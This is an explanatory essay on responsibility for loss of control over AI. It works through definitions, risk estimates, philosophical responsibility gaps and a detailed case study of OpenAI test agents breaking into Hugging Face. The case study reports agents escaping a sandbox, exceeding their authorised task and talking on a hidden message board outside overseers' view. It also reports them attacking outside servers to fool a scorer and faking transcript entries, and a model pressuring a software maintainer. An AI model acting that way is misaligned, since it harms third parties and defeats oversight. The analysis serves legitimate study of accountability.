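# Moral responsibility and accountability for loss of control over advanced AI systems

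## What are loss of control and responsibility?

Loss of control over AI means, roughly, that an AI system acts in ways that no person or organisation can steer or stop. Responsibility for such an event covers who deserves blame, who owes others an explanation, who has to pay for the damage, and who should have prevented it. Two groups of scholars have studied these matters, mostly separately. Computer scientists and policy researchers study how a machine might come to act beyond human direction, which Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener already worried about in the early decades of computing. Philosophers and lawyers study what makes someone a proper target of blame or a lawsuit, and their standard cases tend to involve a person who acts and a harm that follows. With AI, a good deal happens between the person's act and the harm. A developer builds a model, a deployer puts it to use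 (one company can do both), and the model may then plan and carry out many steps with little human direction, in which case people call it an AI agent.

Legislators have begun to include loss of control in their rules. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 classifies it as a critical safety incident that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk that companies have to assess. The two texts do not provide an agreed definition of loss of control.

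### What counts as losing control

The definition with the broadest backing comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. By the report's definition, people have lost control when at least one general-purpose AI system, meaning a system that can do many kinds of task, is running beyond the control of any person or organisation, and they could not get that control back or could do so only at enormous cost. A chatbot that threatens its user has misbehaved, but this is not loss of control, because its developer can quickly switch it off.

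Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which the system evades the people overseeing it. They set aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take back control of them. For active loss to occur, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the access to do so. People choose the setting, so questions of responsibility extend to them too.

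The EU's code sets a much lower threshold for loss of control than the Safety Report, covering risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably happens already. One coding system deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Its user was not directing it reliably, but regaining control was simple, so the Safety Report's definition excludes the case. Stix and colleagues were comparing the code with the report's 2025 edition, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". They noted that this left unclear whether the definition included cases where people could regain control only with extreme difficulty and expense. The 2026 edition includes them. A duty based on the EU's definition can therefore apply to an ordinary software failure, but one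 based on the Safety Report's might first apply when it is too late to enforce.

Loss of control can be divided into three degrees. In a contained deviation, the system does something nobody wanted and its operators stop it by ordinary means. In a temporary escape, the operators lose control of the system for a time, but people later regain it, perhaps at great expense. In an irrecoverable loss, nobody ever regains control. Only irrecoverable losses and escapes that are extremely expensive to reverse meet the Safety Report's definition. Milder cases are partial or temporary losses of control.

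Stix and colleagues have a similar scale, but theirs depends on damage as well as duration. They place events by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The steps are deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Damage of about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment, separates deviation from bounded loss of control. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction.

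The scale rests on little evidence. The 130 works reviewed contained 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate, and four of those 12 end in extinction. The scale also uses the same dollar figure for both axes because it has no separate measure of persistence. An agent that operated for a week without anyone in control and did $50 million of damage would therefore rank only as a deviation. The week without control matters when assessing responsibility, regardless of how much damage the agent did.

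### Losing control at one level and keeping it at another

Control also has to belong to somebody. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that most writing on the subject never explains what control is. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever sets the goals may be a person, a company or a country.

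Their running example is a delivery firm. A driver whose truck skids on a wet road has lost control of the truck, but he may regain it and still arrive. If he cannot, the firm can send a replacement truck, and then the driver has lost control but the firm has not. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers, the firm loses control too. The firm can also lose control of a delivery when nothing breaks, for example when a driver in full control of his truck steals the cargo.

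Their example of a failure that escalates is the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had opened only four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost those compartments but probably still reached New York. It opened five, and they lost the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have arrived, though late. By the time of the collision, much depended on a decision about lifeboats that somebody had made before the voyage.

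Applied to AI, this definition helps an investigator ask who still had power at a given moment, which is a better question than whether "humans" lost control. Suppose an engineer can no longer redirect an agent in the middle of a task, but her manager can still cut off its network access. If the manager does nothing, the manager should have to explain why. However, the definition is so broad that it also covers a broken thermostat. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and doesn't require anything like superintelligence. The definition is therefore poor at separating the extreme cases that worry Bengio and colleagues from ordinary ones.

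### How far experts disagree about the likelihood

Expert opinion on those extreme cases ranges from dismissing them to giving them even odds. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Their views differ because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

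The best-known risk estimates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean of 50.5%, which mainly shows that estimates depend heavily on who is asked.

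Several prominent warnings in the autumn of 2026 were well above the survey's median. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, which is at the high end of expert opinion. A safety researcher at Anthropic, a leading developer, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could be able to seize the internet within a year, perhaps within six months (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the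 researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

None of these figures is a probability of loss of control as the Safety Report defines it. Most are about extinction, and a person could consistently believe that extinction is very unlikely but that a ruinously expensive escape by an AI system is quite likely.

A different approach is to leave probabilities alone and grade the evidence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, took 19 studies of eight properties that a system would need, or that would help it, to escape control. Three of the reviewers independently marked each study on whether its tests measured the property in question, covered its full scope, and would carry over to real use. Six properties came out as "weakly plausible":

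- agency, the capacity to pursue goals and carry out plans autonomously
- strategic deception, creating false beliefs in others to get some result
- reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the developer measures success
- self-preservation, or resisting shutdown
- persuasion
- goal misgeneralisation, which is learning a goal that fitted the training and fails elsewhere

Autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, was "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible".

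"Weakly plausible" means that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, not that the event is improbable. No study was rated good on how well its results carry over to real use, and for the most dangerous abilities, researchers may never be able to run a realistic test responsibly. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Its verdict on situational awareness already looks dated, since Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues say it is the only verdict that changes direction under more generous marking. Veiga recounts that in July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks. The 19 studies lacked this kind of evidence, which comes from real events instead of staged scenarios.

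Current opinion about loss of control matters for blame even though its probability is unsettled. A developer can still dispute how likely a loss of control was, but it can hardly claim that no one had raised the possibility.

### Six things people mean by "responsible"

Suppose a woman is walking her dog in a park. The dog sees a squirrel and lunges, the clip on the lead gives way, and the dog runs across a cycle path. A cyclist swerves, falls and breaks his wrist.

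Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it played a part in bringing it about. The dog, the clip, the squirrel and the woman who chose that path are all causally responsible for the injured wrist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a philosophical book chapter, distinguishes this from moral responsibility with the example of a laboratory scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She caused their deaths, but she is not to blame for them as she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose. The dog started the accident, but people do not hold dogs morally responsible, even for knocking over a vase with a wagging tail.

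Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. For example, a person walking a dog has a duty to keep hold of it, even when nothing goes wrong. If a friend walks the dog, he takes on most of that duty during the walk, but the owner should still tell him if the leash clip is worn.

The cyclist sitting on the ground is probably thinking of blameworthiness. A person is blameworthy if it is fitting for others to blame them. Kiener's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* sets out two conditions for blameworthiness that many philosophers accept. The control condition is that people are to blame only for what was meaningfully in their power. The knowledge condition is that they must also have known, or should have known, what their conduct might lead to.

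When the clip snapped, the woman had no control over the dog. If she had noticed the wear a week earlier and put off buying a new clip, that lack of control hardly excuses her, because she could have replaced the clip then. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for grounding blame for a present failure in an earlier choice that the person did control. If the clip had a hidden factory fault, there is no such choice to trace back to. She did choose to walk a dog near a cycle path, but Kiener argues that taking a justified risk without negligence or recklessness may not be enough for blame.

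It is unclear how specific foresight must be to meet the knowledge condition. Every owner knows that dogs sometimes get loose, but Kiener doubts that such general knowledge is enough. An owner who knows that the clip on their dog's leash is failing has more specific knowledge. AI developers' knowledge is often closer to the general kind, because they know that models misbehave but not what a given model will do or why. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

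Some theorists put less weight on control and foresight and ask what a person's conduct shows about their character, judgement or regard for others. For them, the owner who put off dealing with the clip for a week is to blame if the delay shows that she cared too little about other people in the park. The owner in the factory-fault case is also not to blame on this view.

The cyclist may still rightly ask her what happened, and she owes him a reply. This obligation to explain one's conduct is called answerability, and Kiener stresses that it does not imply guilt. Whether blame follows depends on how good her answer is. She would have a good answer if the clip was new when it broke, but not if she had been meaning to replace it.

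Accountability needs an institution, whereas answerability can arise between any two strangers on a path. Suppose the town licenses dogs and requires owners to report injuries to a warden, who can fine them or take the licence away. The woman then has a standing duty to report to someone who can judge and penalise her. She had that duty before the dog saw the squirrel.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Liability and blame can each exist without the other. Under a negligence rule, the woman pays for the injured wrist only if she failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, she pays however careful she was, even if a factory fault was the cause. A careless owner whose dog runs loose and returns without hurting anyone may deserve blame but owe nothing.

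### Duties beforehand and judgement afterwards

Blame and compensation are backward-looking, since they start with a harm, such as the broken wrist, and trace it to the people responsible. Role responsibility is forward-looking. The woman has a duty to check the clip before she leaves the house, which philosophers call a prospective responsibility. The two kinds are connected because failing in an existing duty is the most common ground for later blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that AI developers have to think harder about possible harms in advance than other engineers do, because nobody can predict exactly what an autonomous system will decide.

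How much backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility can each achieve depends on the degree of loss of control. After a contained deviation or a temporary escape, courts, regulators and injured people can still demand explanations and money. Blame may be just as well deserved after an irrecoverable loss, but at the extreme nobody would be left to assign it and there would be no money to collect. In that case, responsibility can only make a difference beforehand, through duties that particular people hold and that others can check while the system is still under control.

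## What happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. They spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company did not discover the break-in until a week after it ended. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems on their own from start to finish. The escape was temporary because people regained control, and the clean-up cost far less than the extreme sums in the Safety Report's definition.

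Most of the evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. In the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They took no payment and agreed on their questions with OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates (26 June to 13 July) and could remove non-public information. Their investigation did not cover the adequacy of the safeguards or the events of May. The account of what the agents did therefore has outside support, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew comes mostly from OpenAI.

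### What the test was for and what OpenAI switched off

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the model has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI runs tests like this before releasing a model to decide which safeguards it needs.

OpenAI's public products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI removed them for this test and made the models less likely to refuse, because a test with the filters on would mostly have measured the filters. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag worrying behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these already covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding work, but they did not run on this test. OpenAI had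 a good reason to remove the filters, but that reason does not explain the missing monitors, since a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect a model's score. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved those monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

With these layers missing, safety depended on the sandbox, an isolated set of virtual computers. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages, which was connected to the internet.

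Other choices made trouble more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI let some agents work on these tasks with far more computing effort than its customers can get. It later found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these 198. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of the model's training had also accidentally rewarded it for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

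### The warnings before the break-in

The first signs came during training. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that required internet access it did not have, and the agent tried to attack the package service to get online. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

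On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The staff on call still advised that the test did not need to stop. By then, people at OpenAI understood the problem fairly accurately, two weeks before anyone outside the company was harmed.

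Late on 4 July, the agents were so active that they overloaded and crashed the package service, which interrupted their work. The next day, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI also paused some tests that day. On 6 July, it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the package software, and brought a rebuilt service online. Testing resumed on 7 July.

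OpenAI explained the restart by saying that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. But one team had seen the board in late May, and the 27 June responders had described it. That information had apparently not reached the people making the repairs. OpenAI did not name whoever approved the restart.

OpenAI also conceded more in its summary of 26 August than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote that they "should have", which, unlike "could have", means that someone fell short.

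A more serious claim emerged a month later. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced part of a New York Times investigation. The Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times had seen messages, but it relied on anonymous workers for the claim that no new security measures followed. Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, expects the story to be the first exhibit if anyone sues. No court has yet tested the allegations about what executives knew.

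The models' hacking ability should not have been a surprise. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and existing tests had already suggested that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym because it thought its models might be dangerously good at hacking.

### The break-in

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the restart, through a different flaw in the rebuilt service that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. They set up a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of its servers, take full control of at least one, and copy four private code repositories.

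Figures for the size of the attack vary because sources counted different things. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later forensic timeline, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, raised the count to about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. That period is longer than the two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems, presumably because the record includes preparation.

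In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

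The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Another objected to doing unauthorised harm, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, though none did.

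At least 96 of those transcripts also contain entries that the agents faked while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the material.

It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI decided to end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

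### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security signals. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, they were blocked by the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to an openly available model on their own machines. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. It had informed law enforcement but still did not know whose model had carried out the attack.

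OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still running. On 19 July they set off an alert at 12:03 UTC while breaking further into OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

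The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face and seven days after Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was the source. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day.

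In that first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This is true of the activity in its own network, but the alert of 19 July had nothing to do with Hugging Face. OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had not gone public. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and clarified that the "pre-release model" in its statement was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

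CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August. These enquiries do not establish fault.

### Other cases from 2026

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

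Another case involved a tester that had not built the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model did not attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

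In the British case, the institute had given the model internet access, so there was no sandbox to escape. Control was also split between two organizations. Anthropic had shaped how the model tends to behave and the institute had chosen the setting, whereas OpenAI did both in the Hugging Face case.

Covino and colleagues regard the Hugging Face break-in as new because in two earlier episodes someone had asked for roughly what happened. Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but people directed the work. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, broke out of a sandbox after a simulated user told it to, and it did not go on to attack anyone.

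### A rogue model or a failed container?

People worried about catastrophic risk saw the incident as confirming their warnings. The campaign group ControlAI renewed its call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves around a goal that nobody had set, and most carried on even when they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds.

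The legal scholar Kate Klonick rejects the story that the models went rogue. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed an outside company to harm. She quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She also thinks the rogue story suits OpenAI, because an apology that dwells on how capable the models are also advertises them before an upcoming share offering, and draws legislators towards kill switches when they should be looking at audits, security standards and liability. She does not claim that OpenAI staged the attack.

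Klonick was writing on 29 July, four weeks before the detailed reports, so she could not have known about the decision of 27 June, the restart of 7 July or the monitors that were not running. Much of what the reports contain supports her. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view of OpenAI's report. OpenAI's own experiments also support her. When the company reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

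Her claim that someone simply "left the door open" is less convincing, because the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. OpenAI could not have foreseen those particular flaws, but it had known since 5 July that agents had taken over the same package service by finding a flaw of this kind. Kiener doubts that knowing models sometimes misbehave is enough for blame, but OpenAI's foresight was more specific than that.

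Klonick's reading is more useful for assigning responsibility because it identifies choices that people could have made differently. But it is incomplete without part of the other reading, because if OpenAI had been just as careless with ordinary software, the software would have crashed or leaked data, but it would not have looked for a way into another company's servers.

### Who could have prevented it

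The table separates groups within OpenAI because they had different powers and knew different things.

| Party | Power to prevent or limit the harm | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's executives | Could delay tests and require monitoring | Two employees had warned them months earlier about poor monitoring, according to the New York Times |
| OpenAI staff who designed and ran the test | Chose the tasks, computing effort and safeguards | That the models might be capable hackers; the test's authors had said that some tasks might be impossible |
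| OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May | Could pass on a warning; its power to stop tests is unclear | That an agent was using the board, and that agents had reached the internet against the rules |
| OpenAI responders on 27 June | Could advise stopping the test, and advised against it | That agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network |
| OpenAI leaders handling the 5 July incident | Oversaw the repairs before testing resumed | That agents had gained administrator control; by OpenAI's account, not that the board existed |
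| Hugging Face | Could fix flaws in its own systems; shut the agents out on 13 July | Nothing of OpenAI's test; learned whose agents they were on 20 July |
| JFrog, maker of the package software | Could fix flaws once it knew of them | Learned of one flaw on 6 July, but not of those that agents used afterwards |
| Users who had left credentials exposed | Could have cancelled or protected them | Probably nothing of the danger |
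| The AI agents | Could decline to take part, as a few did; none alerted a human | Their written reasoning often identified the attack as outside their task |

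## If nobody controlled the system, can anyone be blamed?

No person was directing OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. People had made many of the choices that led to the attack, but the agents chose to attack, and philosophers typically doubt that software can deserve blame. An argument from 2004 concludes that nobody is to blame in cases like this. If that argument is sound, having less control over its system gives a developer a better excuse.

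### Matthias's argument about learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. They hold the maker responsible if a candle explodes, but the owner if he burns his house down while using the candle normally. Matthias explains this by control. The owner knows what an object will do from its operating manual or, for a candle, from common knowledge, so he can control what happens as long as it behaves as specified.

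Learning machines upset this arrangement. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. A machine that learns can change its own behaviour through experience, so its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
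3. The operator often cannot control it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
4. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

Matthias concludes that morality and law face a responsibility gap, and that they have to find some way of dealing with it.

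He supports the second step with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes code line by line can inspect every instruction, so any error is the programmer's. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights, and its developer cannot read in those weights what it has learned and has to find out by testing. Reinforcement learning takes away more control because the system learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes to improve. When an agent acts out of its maker's sight, the maker also loses the chance to step in.

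One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible for it. In a footnote he adds that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but the main replies to his argument build on it.

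Matthias is less convincing in another footnote. He sets aside the fact that makers can often predict how a learning machine will perform on average, because a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors. But people can be at fault without being certain that harm will follow. A company that knows one in a thousand of its lifts will drop a passenger down the shaft knows enough to be blamed when one does.

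### Sparrow's process of elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for a similar gap in responsibility by ruling out the candidates for blame one at a time. He imagines an autonomous military aircraft that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

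Sparrow first considers the weapon's programmers. Blaming them would be fair if they had been negligent. But they may have told the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target, in which case the buyer has accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

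Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they would if an artillery shell landed off target. Sparrow replies that a shell does not choose its target, and that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for those choices. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because he thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer and that no foreseeable weapon will have one.

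Sparrow argues that in a just war it must be possible to hold somebody responsible for each death, because killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them like vermin. Matthias does not use this moral premise. Sparrow concludes from it that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all, whereas Matthias thinks that people will keep using learning machines.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier to explain how it could be too autonomous for its commander to be responsible for what it does, yet not be responsible itself. He writes that when child armies fight, no one is in control and no one is responsible for the civilians who die. This seems wrong about the adults. A commander who arms children and sends them into a village is to blame for what follows because he let loose fighters whom nobody could control. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to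 blame for sending them but not for each killing. The same could be said of AI, but the people who released the system could still be blamed for releasing it.

### What goes missing when nobody is to blame

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) accepts that a responsibility gap should not trouble strict retributivists, who think that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to. If nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. Danaher worries about how everyone else will react to the gap.

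Danaher draws on experiments by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, which suggest that people punish according to how wrong an act was and how blameworthy the person is, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. When a robot injures someone, people will therefore look for a culprit. But Danaher holds that people deserve retributive blame only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The makers of a robot that has learned to do something unexpected will often not meet this condition. Even if they deserve some blame, they probably worked in a large team, and each member's share will be too small to match the harm. Danaher's "retribution gap" is the mismatch between people's desire to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves punishment.

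Danaher thinks that strict liability or insurance funds could compensate victims fairly easily, but compensation does not close this gap. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted to see individual bankers punished, and fines on banks did not satisfy them. If the public cannot find a culprit who deserves punishment, people may blame someone who doesn't, or lose trust in courts that refuse to convict anyone. Danaher considers holding senior managers responsible for their robots as commanders are held responsible for their troops, but this could also produce scapegoats. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for war crimes committed by his troops in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

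The machine can also serve as a scapegoat. In an experiment that Danaher cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. He warns that manufacturers could exploit this tendency to draw blame away from themselves. Klonick similarly complains that the story of a rogue model suits OpenAI.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They describe four gaps:

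- **Culpability:** nobody is a fair target of blame for a wrong. After a crash involving an automated car, the driver, the manufacturer and the software company may each have a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Some US states allocated welfare benefits using software from private contractors who could not or would not explain its mistakes.
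- **Active responsibility:** people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. A technology manager may sincerely believe that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern.

Matthias's argument is about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies created gaps in culpability long before machine learning, through the problem of many hands: when many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to blame any of them. These gaps matter partly because people who can expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful.

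A gap in active responsibility, by contrast, does not excuse anyone. The manager who never thought about privacy had control over her product and failed to use that control, so she may well be to blame.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Almost everyone blames a drunk driver who can't brake in time, because he was sober when he chose to start drinking. Tracing blame back to an earlier choice in this way gives a simple reply to Matthias, which is that whoever decided to install the lift can be blamed even though nobody controlled it when it stranded the executive.

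Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) develop this reply in detail in *Artificial agents*. They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make its actions possible. A fully autonomous machine has no operators, but its enablers can be indirectly to blame for what it does. Similarly, someone who sabotages another person's car may be to blame for the resulting crash even if they were elsewhere when it happened.

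They think philosophers who see a responsibility gap have usually overlooked either these enablers or the possibility that the harm was an accident and nobody is to blame. They also object to Sparrow's comparison with a human pilot. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and it does not seem troubling that young children escape blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. By definition, a gap exists when blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but no human can take the blame. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can only be a reason to do something if doing it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to assign it, which contradicts the condition that no human can take it.

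If the machine cannot be blamed, this argument works against gaps in which blame really is fitting. It does not apply to Danaher's gap, which requires only that people want to blame someone. A harm can, without contradiction, seem to call for blame but have no culprit. One could also deny that people have a reason to do something only if they can do it, since a bankrupt debtor arguably still has a reason to pay.

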